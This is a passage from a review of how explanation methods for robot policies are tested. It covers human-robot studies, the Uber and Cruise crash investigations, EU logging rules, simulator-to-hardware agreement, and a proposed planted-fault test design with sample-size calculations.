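Virtual reality puts the person in the same apparent space as the robot. In *Immersive Explainability*, de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025) used it to show 24 people how a policy trained by reinforcement learning steered a robot around furniture. The policy used lidar, which measures distances with a laser, to detect obstacles. Each object had a white outline, which was thicker the more strongly the object influenced the robot's speed, according to a feature attribution. After watching the robot move for three seconds, participants ranked five objects by their importance to the robot.

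The agreement between their rankings and the correct order, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.42 without the outlines to 0.52 with them. Five objects form ten pairs, so people put about 7.6 pairs in the right order instead of 7.1. The "correct" order came from the same attributions that produced the outlines, so the test shows that people could read the outlines, but not whether the attributions were faithful to the policy.

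Participants also rated how well they could perceive, understand and predict what the robot was doing. The average rating was 4.6 out of 7 with neither display, and 5.5 with either the outlines or the laser beams alone. Yet the beams had no reliable effect on the rankings, so people felt that they understood the robot better without reliably doing better at the task. Neither display significantly changed trust.

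*A Decade of Human–Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (Helgert, Straßmann and Eimler, 2026) reviews 33 studies that used virtual, augmented or mixed reality to study social robots. In 15 of them, participants didn't interact with the robot. In 12, a hidden person controlled it. Twenty-nine studies took place in laboratories. The other four were field studies, and all of them used augmented reality, which adds virtual objects to a view of the real surroundings.

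Many of these studies reported delays, a narrow field of view or inaccurate tracking, and some provided no sense of touch. Their samples were often small and mostly students. Helgert and colleagues excluded industrial robots, so their review offers little evidence about robot arms. Touch could matter more there because, for example, a person handing a box to a virtual arm can't feel whether the gripper has taken the weight.

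### Explanations from a robot in the room

In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) developed explanations for a robot learning to find its way through several rooms to a table. Reinforcement learning often produces Q-values, which estimate the future reward from each action. The researchers converted these into probabilities of success, so the robot could report a 95.8% chance of reaching the table instead of a Q-value of 0.744.

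Cruz and colleagues ran nearly all of their experiments in simulation. Their real-world check involved one end user and two situations, and they call it a proof of concept that needs further experiments before anyone can draw meaningful conclusions. An explanation that gives the robot about a 96% chance of reaching the table is easier to understand and to believe than the Q-value behind it, although it contains no more information. That belief is warranted only if the real robot reaches the table in about 96 of 100 such attempts.

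*Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023) is the closest physical counterpart to the study by Das and colleagues. It adapted that study's levels of explanation for a Baxter robot, which worked with each of 55 people to fill a shelf. The robot was meant to fail with 9 of the 16 objects. At the lowest level it said, "I can't carry the object". The middle level added that the object was too heavy for its arm, and the highest level also mentioned the last step that had worked.

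Success in repairing failures depended on the type of failure as well as the level of detail in the explanation. People's satisfaction depended partly on what the robot had told them in earlier rounds.

The results aren't directly comparable with the online ones, because Baxter also asked for what it needed (for example, "Hand it to me"), while Das and colleagues' participants had to work out the solution themselves. Baxter also shook its head and gestured after each failure. The researchers added these movements when pilot participants struggled to understand the shorter explanations.

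A laboratory study can still leave out parts of ordinary use. Khanna and colleagues timed each repair from the moment the robot stopped talking, so they didn't count the extra time people spent listening to longer explanations. They also excluded 12 participants because the robot had failed in ways they hadn't planned, although in ordinary use those failures most need explaining.

The more recent *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) measured what people do after an explanation from a physical robot. People taught a Franka arm by demonstration. If their demonstrations varied widely in some respect, such as the arm's distance from a laptop, the robot said it was uncertain about that aspect and asked for more demonstrations. People then gave more useful demonstrations than they did with no guidance or after simply watching the robot. This is good evidence that an explanation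 can help someone beside a real arm, but the explanations covered gaps in what the robot had been taught, not the reason for a particular action.

### The same behaviour on a screen and in person

A few studies have directly compared screens with physical robots, but most did not include explanations. In *Vid2Real HRI* (Hauser, Chan and colleagues, 2024), 385 people watched first-person videos of a robot that needed help getting through a door. The robot's behaviour affected how socially intelligent it seemed and how willing people were to help. A replication with 26 people and a real robot confirmed the findings for two of the four behaviours. The researchers had calculated from the online results that 22 people would be enough, but a sample that small can reliably detect only large effects. Detecting a benefit as small as half a pair in a ranking task would require a much larger study.

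Other effects seem to shrink in person. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) found that a robot's behaviour and the way researchers described it influenced how much of a mind people attributed to it, but only in virtual settings. People rated the physical robot highly in every condition. If the same is true of explanations, an explanation that changes people's opinions of a robot on a screen could make little difference when the robot is physically present and already makes a strong impression. However, a direct test of whether the description mattered more in the virtual setting was not quite significant (p = 0.069), and the researchers recommend a larger study.

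In *Transferring Studies Across Embodiments*, Li (2022) compared people's reactions to confusing conversations with a physical Pepper robot and with an animated character. The reactions were similar in several ways, but Li concluded that an animated character is not a true substitute for a robot.

*Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (Frederiksen, 2026) provides the comparison closest to explanation. A conversational system guided people through a wiring repair, with virtual wires in an earlier online study and real wires in the new one. In the physical study, 19 of the 20 people completed the repair.

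| Average rating | Virtual wires | Real wires | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.21 | 4.60 | 0.37 |
| Perceived understanding | 4.21 | 4.25 | 0.89 |
| Trust and competence | 5.74 | 4.87 | 0.037 |
| Social presence | 5.55 | 4.09 | 0.0005 |

The guidance seemed just as helpful with real wires as online, but people trusted the system less. Online ratings alone would therefore have overestimated how much people would trust it in person.

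The "robot" in the physical study was an animated face on a laptop, so the comparison is between virtual and physical wires. The two groups also differed in size and may have differed in other ways. *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (2024) achieved a closer match by building simulated and physical versions of one assembly task, with identical pictures of what to build and a traffic light to control people's pace.

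### Risk, time pressure, noise and divided attention

Frederiksen suggests that trust fell because people handling real connectors worried about making mistakes. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure worry. Risk is hard to study because researchers have good reasons to remove it. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 people came to the laboratory to correct a robot arm's behaviour, but they watched it in simulation because some of the methods being compared made the arm move erratically. Someone standing beside the arm would want an explanation for such movement.

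The evidence on urgent situations comes from a game in which 38 people fought a simulated fire with a robot teammate that declined to help immediately (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *When Robots Say No*). Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained why, but it recovered better over time with an explanation. In a real fire, the first few seconds after the refusal could matter most, and in the game the explanation made little difference to trust at that point.

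Trust can also recover without an explanation. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot working and then bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Their confidence in the robot dropped after a failure and returned once they had seen it succeed. To show that an explanation restored trust, a study therefore needs a comparison group that sees the same successes without the explanation, as Webb and colleagues' study had.

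Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues regard tests during interaction as the gold standard because observers can concentrate fully on an explanation, while people working with a robot also have to watch the task. *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) provides some direct evidence on divided attention. Participants played a video game while monitoring a robot, and the study used their attention to measure trust. Explanations made a difference at first, but after several trials people trusted the robot equally with or without them. The participants' survey answers didn't reveal how their trust had changed, which is a problem for the many studies that rely on questionnaires.

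Spoken explanations are presumably harder to follow beside running machinery, but neither Khanna and colleagues nor Frederiksen varied the background noise. Baxter repeated itself up to five times if a person didn't fix the problem, which would help someone who had misheard but could distract someone already reaching for the box.

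## Accident investigations and records from robots in use

No published study appears to have evaluated an explanation method on robots in routine service. Such a study would collect the explanations robots produced during ordinary work and check them against the real causes of the robots' failures.

General-purpose robot policies have only recently reached workplaces. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, where a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts with 96% success. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes the robot taking metal brackets from bins of loose parts and putting them in trays in the order each car needed.

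Google DeepMind also uses Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose AI model, to help researchers work out from video why a task failed, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). The 96% is the robot's success rate, and the company does not appear to have published a comparable figure for the diagnoses. Another new method checks the robot's reasoning while it acts. In the company's evaluations, safe task completion rose by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. This suggests that the checks make the robot safer, but not that the reasoning explains its actions.

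The closest evidence from robots in use comes from investigations of self-driving car accidents. Investigators must explain a single event from whatever records survive, much like a technician looking into the missed bowl. Both cars described here used separate components to detect objects, predict their paths and plan a response, unlike the Alpamayo driving model, which produces its text and driving path together.

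### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car's system registered. The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 71 km/h.

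| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between staying still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
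| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

These unstable labels led to wrong predictions for two reasons. Whenever a label changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, so it lost its record of the woman moving across the road. It also assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane, and that anything labelled "other" was stationary.

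The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The system also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, and would brake that hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. By our calculation, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began, and would have needed about 27 metres to stop at that limit. When the delay ended, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

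Uber supplied these data, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists one person from Uber and one from Volvo in the three-person group that examined the automation. Evidence from other sources is therefore especially valuable. The Volvo's original control modules separately recorded the car's last few seconds, and their data on its movement agreed with Uber's.

The operator told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet that connected her to the driving system, but the tablet's log showed no such interaction. Records from a video service showed that her account had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

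Even the video of the road was misleading, because the woman becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact, which suggests that nobody could have seen her much earlier. Four days after the crash, police placed an officer with a bicycle near the same spot under the same lighting. A second officer, driving the car involved in the crash, could see the first from 194 metres away.

The NTSB also considered what would have prevented the death. Uber's system switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with that braking active, using 20 variations of the woman's movement, and the car avoided her in 17. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a physical test supported its result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard Volvo toward a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the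 dummy or slowed considerably.

Uber ran a simulation with newer software, which correctly labelled the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is weaker evidence about why the old software failed, because Uber had changed several things at once. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and no longer delayed braking. Rerunning the simulation with one change at a time would have shown how much each mattered.

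The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. These findings identify what people could have done differently, but not why the system labelled a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle.

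One passage in the NTSB's report attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to the lack of a crosswalk. But the report also describes the system as able to identify pedestrians away from crosswalks, although it did not treat them as intending to cross. The lack of a crosswalk therefore helps to explain the predicted paths but not the labels. The bicycle at her side may have caused the classifier to mislabel her, or the classifier's training data may have included too few similar scenes. The log provides no evidence for one explanation over the other. Engineers could test the first by removing the bicycle from the recorded sensor data and running the classifier again.

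### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped briefly, and then dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. In a filing to a state regulator, Cruise (2024) released a redacted copy of Exponent's analysis, along with a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with regulators.

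Exponent analyzed the collision separately from the dragging. The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Cruise's system had tracked the Nissan and the woman accurately, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it did not account for a possible collision between them when it planned the Cruise car's path.

The woman landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that this was also the last moment when a command to brake could have prevented contact. The system first commanded braking 0.25 seconds before the impact, which slowed the car only from 30.7 to 29.9 km/h. Research suggests that human drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, so Exponent concluded that a person would probably have hit her too.

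The dragging had a different cause. After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based partly on which side of the car had made contact, which it determined from the object's tracked position immediately before the impact. At that moment, the lidar sensors used for tracking had only the woman's raised leg in view, and the software wrongly placed her beside the car. It therefore registered a side impact, which called for pulling over into the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

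The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify its position as a suitable place to stop, and the car set off again. It finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. The woman's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person. A witness could easily have assumed that the car stopped because it had detected her.

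Exponent found that a labelling error recorded in the log did not cause the dragging. Before the impact, the system had stopped labelling the woman consistently as a pedestrian, but the software responded in the same way to a collision with anything other than a vehicle. If the label had been right and the position still wrong, the car would still have tried to pull over. Exponent needed to know the software's rules to reach this conclusion, because the log shows only that the labelling error came before the dragging.

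Exponent also inspected the car, read the police report and checked 19 maintenance orders, and found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed. However, it relied on data from Cruise and interviews with Cruise staff, and examined the recordings with a program Cruise had developed. It said it could not guarantee that Cruise's material was accurate or complete, and that it had not had time to evaluate every relevant part of the software.

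Cruise's first account shows how an incomplete recording can mislead. The first video available to its staff lasted 14 seconds and ended before the car dragged the woman. Soon after midnight, they drafted a statement for journalists saying that the car had stopped as soon as it hit her. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer told colleagues that other technical data showed the car had moved again. A 45-second video later confirmed this. A contractor at the scene had already photographed a trail of blood behind the car.

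Exponent found that the system's failure to anticipate the woman entering the car's lane contributed to the collision. Cruise used a deep-learning model to predict how people and vehicles would move. The model's training data may have included no comparable crash, or the model may have given the danger too low a probability to affect the plan, and these explanations call for different repairs. The published analysis doesn't establish whether either explanation is right, and the Uber investigation also left a question about a learned component unanswered. Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre at Stanford Law School, described the technical analysis as heavily redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether Exponent investigated these explanations.

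### What logs leave out

In both investigations, the explanations were most convincing where engineers had specified how the software should respond. The log recorded the input to a rule, such as "side impact", and the rule determined what the car did next. For the learned components, investigators could see the outputs but not why the components produced them.

A policy that goes directly from camera images to movements leaves even less to examine. An equally detailed log from the arm that missed the bowl would contain the camera images, the joint angles and the command that closed the gripper three centimetres too early. No entry would show that the policy timed its grip by the mug, and a recording of the policy's internal activity would still need interpreting.

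Engineers need logs to find out why a robot acted as it did, because they can't rerun its decision offline without them. Besides the video and a list of commands, a rerun requires the exact version of the policy, the timing of every input and any random noise the policy used to generate its actions. If the manufacturer has updated the policy since the accident and kept no copy of the old one, nobody can repeat the decision.

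### What the law requires

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, will require some of these records. For machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, manufacturers must make it possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and to retain the data for one year. The regulation also requires a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software, available for five years after each upload. National authorities can ask for these records to check that a machine complies.

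The requirement to record decisions applies only to software that performs a safety function. It would cover a learned detector that stops an arm when somebody comes too close, but it might not cover a policy that only decides how to grasp a bowl.

The EU AI Act (2024/1689) requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The systems must also be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine, that needs an independent conformity assessment.

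The date for this category was originally August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest, and legislators also debated leaving AI in machinery to the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers need to check the amended Act to find the current date and whether its logging rules apply directly to their robots.

Neither law requires the maker of a learned robot policy to show that an explanation is correct. A manufacturer could log every sentence that a robot wrote before acting, and meet its record-keeping duty, even if the sentences had no influence on what the robot did. The AI Act does give people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but only those that significantly affect them in listed areas such as employment and credit, so it would rarely apply to a robot's movements.

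IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closer to requiring a correct explanation. It describes transparent information as honest, relevant to the causes of an action and meaningful to the recipient. An honest developer can still be wrong about the cause, so they would need evidence from tests as well as a log to meet this description for a learned policy.

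## What a convincing hardware test would require

These tests would be much cheaper if researchers could run them in a simulator. Simulators have become good at predicting how often a robot will succeed, but that isn't enough to test an explanation of why it failed.

### How well simulators predict success

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, ran the same policies, trained on real robot data, on physical robots and in a simulator called SIMPLER. They tuned the simulated motors until recorded commands moved the simulated arm along the path the real arm had taken. They also put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real textures onto the objects and the arm.

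They compared success rates using Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 when the simulated and real rates lie on a rising straight line. They also used a second score, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, they found the largest real difference in success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, then averaged these differences over all the policies. A score of 0 means the simulator ranked every pair correctly.

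For six policies on a Google robot, r averaged 0.924 and the rank violation averaged 0.056. Error on recorded demonstrations, an open-loop measure, gave an r of only 0.308. One of the six policies was saved near the start of training, and including such a weak policy makes a high correlation easier to get.

Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *H2RBench*, report broadly similar agreement between simulation and real hardware. They compared four methods for training robots partly on videos of people, using four tasks, for 16 pairs of method and task. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.971 when the methods used only robot demonstrations and 0.894 when they also used the human videos. The simulator's ranking of the methods was least accurate for stacking bowls, which requires precise alignment and stable contact.

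Part of this correlation comes from differences in task difficulty. Pushing a ring onto a peg is much harder than putting a mug on a plate, so a simulator that reproduces only this difference will already produce a fairly high r across the 16 pairs. Xiao and colleagues also trained separate policies for the two settings, using simulated robot demonstrations for one and real ones for the other. Their result shows that a training method that works well in the simulator usually works well on the robot. It can't show whether an explanation carries over from the simulator to the robot, because no policy ran in both.

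Two newer simulators have a similar limitation, because they test policies that have been adapted to the simulator. Jain, Zhang and colleagues, in *POLARIS*, build simulated scenes from short videos of real rooms, partly because SIMPLER can't supply images from a moving wrist camera. Results in these scenes did not rank the policies reliably at first, so the researchers briefly trained each policy further on data that included about 350 simulated demonstrations. The correlation with real performance then averaged 0.83 over six scenes, but the simulator and the robot were no longer running the same policy. Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *R2S-Eval*, also adapt policies to their simulator, and they explicitly avoid assuming that the adapted policy is identical to the real one. Average real and simulated success rates for their six VLAs differed by less than five percentage points.

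Jain and colleagues also tested LIBERO, the benchmark used in much of the research on VLA explanations. After training on LIBERO data, nearly all of their policies succeeded in LIBERO 90% to 95% of the time, but their performance on a real robot ranged from poor to good. An explanation of why a policy succeeds in LIBERO may therefore leave out what makes it perform well or poorly on hardware.

### Why matching success rates can hide different causes

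Two robot policies can fail about equally often for different reasons. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, and when it failed, it was usually because it couldn't grasp the bar or dropped it early. The second succeeded in 14 of 20. It picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar in the wrong place.

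A single policy can also have the same success rate in two settings but fail for different reasons in each. Suppose the bowl policy succeeds 80% of the time both in a simulator and on a physical arm. It fails in the simulator because the rim is too slippery, and on the arm because the camera image arrives late. The simulator predicts the arm's success rate perfectly, but every correct explanation of a simulated failure would be wrong for the arm.

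Success rates in a simulator and on a robot can be highly correlated without being equal. If three policies succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time in the simulator and 20%, 30% and 40% of the time on the robot, r is exactly 1 and the rank violation is 0. Yet in at least 40 of every 100 attempts, the best policy fails on the robot where it would have succeeded in the simulator, and nobody can explain those failures by studying simulated failures.

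Simulators can still suggest causes worth testing on hardware. Li and colleagues found that a policy called Octo-Base never succeeded in their simulator when the arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the corrected versions. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the change. They then wrapped the real arm in several kinds of gift paper and confirmed that Octo-Base's performance dropped more than RT-1-X's.

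### A design for the test

No published study appears to combine everything that a convincing test of an explanation method would need. The following design is our own synthesis of methods that researchers have mostly used separately:

1. The same policy checkpoint, meaning one saved copy of the learned numbers, runs in the simulator and on the robot.
2. Researchers plant faults with known causes, such as a covered camera, changed friction or a shifted object, and mix them in random order with ordinary attempts.
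3. People who don't know which fault was present score the explanations.
4. They also score random explanations and very simple ones, without knowing which are which.
5. The robot carries out the interventions that the explanations suggest.
6. Failed attempts run their course unless they could injure someone or cause damage.
7. Researchers repeat the test in new scenes and on a second robot.

A hardware test needs planted faults because nobody can observe the true cause of a naturally occurring failure, as *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) points out. That study plants the causes of failure in a simulator. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) also uses a simulator, where it plants sensor, motor and gripper faults that range from minor to critical and begin suddenly or gradually. Grading faults by severity would be useful on hardware too, since a smudged lens is probably harder to diagnose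 than a covered one.

A robot's policy may include more than its checkpoint. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes robots in which a general-purpose AI model plans the task and uses other programs to see and move. It cites a system that performed substantially better after gaining a memory of earlier attempts, although its planner and vision-language-action model stayed the same. For such a robot, researchers would also have to keep the memory, instructions and available tools the same in simulation and on hardware.

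### One planted fault, from set-up to score

In this example, the camera is now straight on the arm that uses the mug to time its grip. Researchers move the mug four centimetres toward the arm and leave the bowl where it was. The numbers below are invented to show how the test works.

One researcher arranges the table from a randomised list. Another, who hasn't seen the list, runs the robot and judges success by a written rule that the bowl must stay at least ten centimetres above the table for three seconds. The arm succeeds in 19 of 20 attempts with the mug in its usual place and in 3 of 20 with the mug moved.

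**Checking the cause.** Moving the mug raises the failure rate from 5% to 85%. If these rates are accurate, at least 16 of the 17 failures with the mug moved, or (0.85 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 94%, would not have happened otherwise. The remaining one might have happened anyway, and nobody can replay it to find out. Ground truth on hardware is therefore slightly uncertain even when researchers plant the fault themselves. To reduce that uncertainty, they should choose faults that cause failure nearly every time in tasks that otherwise nearly always succeed.

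*Alpha* (2026), which plants faults in a simulator, also raises the question of whether any competent controller would have failed under the same fault. A person steering the arm remotely could pick up the bowl wherever the mug was, so this failure comes from a weakness in the policy. If the researchers had greased the rim instead, the person might have dropped the bowl too, and the right explanation would be that the bowl was slippery.

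Suppose the full test also includes a covered wrist camera, a greased rim and a bowl that somebody moves after the arm starts moving. To score the explanations, assessors read each one without watching the video, because otherwise they might work out the cause themselves. They choose one of the four faults, "no fault" or "can't tell".

The explanation "the gripper closed too early" is true but could describe several of these faults, so it should earn no credit for identifying the cause, while "the policy timed its grip by the mug, which was closer than usual" should earn full credit. *RoboDx* (2026) applies a similarly strict standard to faults in robot software by scoring both whether an AI agent identifies the exact fault and whether the repaired robot behaves correctly.

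A convincing test would compare the method's explanations with two alternatives. For the first, researchers give each failure an explanation written for another failure, chosen at random. With four equally common faults, these explanations will be right about a quarter of the time. For the second, a vision-language model could diagnose each failure from the video alone. A method that reads the policy's internal activity should do better than the vision-language model when the fault is a moved mug, because nothing in the video looks obviously wrong.

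A high score may also come from a clue that has nothing to do with the failure. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, a classifier that scored 0.99 did badly on a camera angle it hadn't seen, because it had learned to recognise the scene. The study also retrains its classifiers on scrambled labels. If accuracy stays above chance, the data contain a leak. In the bowl test, a leak could occur if the researchers planted every mug fault in the afternoon, when the light was different.

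**Intervening on the robot.** If the policy times its grip by the mug, moving the mug two centimetres farther away should make the gripper close later, even though the bowl hasn't moved. The researchers run these attempts on the physical arm and measure where the gripper closes. As a control, they move a spoon by the same distance. If the explanation involves a specific internal feature, they steer that feature and several random ones at the same strength, within limits that are safe for the arm. Ahmed and colleagues list a steering check on their physical robot as future work.

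A convincing hardware test would let the failure continue. After missing the bowl, the arm might try again, push the mug over or stop moving. These behaviours could help distinguish causes, but a recording that stops about two seconds after the failure begins, as Ahmed and colleagues' did, could miss them.

**Repeating the test in the simulator.** The same checkpoint then runs on the same layouts in simulation. If the simulated arm also misses and the method again identifies the mug, the explanation holds in both settings for this fault. If the simulated arm picks up the bowl, the simulator has failed to reproduce the problem, even if it predicts the policy's overall success rate well.

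### How many attempts are enough

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Ahmed and colleagues' notes named the right failure in three of eight cases on their stove task, or 37.5%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to find the range of true rates compatible with such a result. For an observed rate p in n attempts, it runs between

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For three out of eight, this gives about 14% to 69%. The method could be worse than guessing among four causes, or right more than two-thirds of the time.

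The table shows our calculations of how many attempts researchers would need for firmer conclusions. The first three rows use 95% confidence. The numbers of attempts in the last two rows would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't.

| Conclusion | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% of explanations are wrong, after seeing no errors | 59 |
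| Fewer than 5% are wrong, after seeing one error | 93 |
| Fewer than 1% are wrong, after seeing no errors | 299 |
| One method is right 80% of the time and another 60% | About 80 per method |
| One method is right 80% of the time and another 70% | About 290 per method |

The figure of 59 comes from asking how long a run of correct explanations could be down to luck. If 5% of explanations were wrong, the chance of n correct ones in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. For comparing two methods with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the approximate formula is

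n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between 80% and 60% accuracy requires about 78 failures per group (7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04). Two methods can explain the same failures, so roughly 80 could serve both, but comparing one method's accuracy in a simulator and on a robot requires about 80 in each setting.

Researchers can't reach these numbers by counting frames of video, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. If the method blames the camera in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. When each rollout has m frames and the correlation between scores from the same rollout is ρ, n frames contain about as much information as

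n / [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

independent observations. Eight rollouts of 500 frames each provide 4,000 frames, but with ρ = 0.9 they are worth only about nine independent observations. For the same reason, researchers who train a failure detector must keep all the frames of a rollout together. If they put some in the training set and others in the test set, the detector will be tested on near-copies of what it has already seen.

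Even whole rollouts can be less independent than they look. In Kress-Gazit and colleagues' tests, one shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, but after somebody reorganised the laboratory, it failed all eight attempts from previously used starting arrangements. Twenty attempts in one afternoon share lighting, camera position and furniture, so a test should be spread over several days and layouts.

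### Cost, damage and repeatability

The most obvious objection to this design is the robot time it needs. Suppose researchers need 80 failures and the planted faults cause failure 85% of the time. That takes about 94 attempts, and adding 56 ordinary attempts makes 150. At five minutes each, including resetting the table, they would take 12.5 hours. Running the full set in three scenes on each of two robots would take 75 hours. That is a lot for a small laboratory but not for a company preparing to sell the robot.

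Automation can reduce the work. *AutoEval* (2025) describes physical robots that test policies around the clock with little human help and produce results that closely match tests run by people. Outside researchers can submit policies online to two of these test stations. Similar stations could plant simple faults, such as dimming a lamp or closing a shutter over a lens, but greasing a bowl would still require a person.

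Researchers can also stop a test early when the answer is clear, if they use a method designed for this. *AnyRank* (2026) notes that stopping whenever the results look good increases the risk of a false positive, and that hardware tests are often too small for common statistical approximations to be reliable. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents an early-stopping method for trials that either succeed or fail. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extends early stopping to scores that give partial credit. It reports that robot manipulation tests are often limited to 10 to 60 trials, and that its method can reduce the number required by up to 70%.

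It works by keeping a running total of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the researchers update it:

X_new = X_old × [ 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀) ]

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen using only earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The researchers can therefore check X after every pair and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

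The same calculation would work for explanations. With ξ fixed at 0.5, X grows by half when the new method is right and the old one wrong, halves in the opposite case, and stays the same when they tie. Eight wins without a loss would be enough to stop the test, since 1.5⁸ is about 26.

Damage is a more serious objection, and it limits which faults researchers can test on hardware. An arm with a covered camera could hit the table. Researchers can first run each fault in a simulator, as *Failing Gracefully* does to measure collision forces, and then begin on hardware with the mildest version. They can use soft objects, limit the arm's speed and force, and keep people out of reach. Some faults will remain too dangerous, such as a brake failure on an arm holding a heavy load. Evidence on those will have to come from simulation, and researchers should say so when they make any claim about the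 explanation.

Poor repeatability is the hardest problem to remove. Wang and colleagues note that small changes in object placement, contact or the robot's state can alter the outcome of a hardware trial, and that repeated tests may rank the same policies differently. Two practices that Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend for evaluating policies would also suit tests of explanations. The first is to alternate between policies within a session, so that a change in the light affects them all, and not tell the evaluator which one is running. The second is to have one person write the success criteria and another apply them, because this exposes ambiguous wording.

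To repeat a hardware test, other laboratories need to know exactly how it was done. Ortega, Wiest and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance*, describe a system that automatically records which files, settings and software produced each result. They built it for simulated tests but point out that physical ones are even harder to repeat because they depend on unique equipment, calibration and local conditions. When the test is of an explanation, the record should include the policy checkpoint, the reference data and the version of the explanation method.

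Testing at several sites shows whether a result depends on one laboratory. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at different institutions choose their own tasks and compare two policies without knowing which is which. The project has collected more than 600 comparisons. *RoboColosseum* (2026) points out that RoboArena uses only one type of robot and that its open-ended design makes it hard to change one factor at a time. A test of explanations would therefore need to use the same list of faults at every site, with each site supplying its own objects, rooms and robots.

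### How much evidence each use needs

An engineer debugging a robot can check each explanation before acting on it, so even a mediocre method may be worth using. If a fault has four equally likely causes, checking them in random order takes 2.5 checks on average. If the engineer first checks the suggestion of a method that is right 60% of the time, the average falls to 1.8. A test on a few dozen planted faults that compares the method with simple explanations would be enough to show that it saves time. Simulated evidence may be enough to decide whether the method is worth trying.

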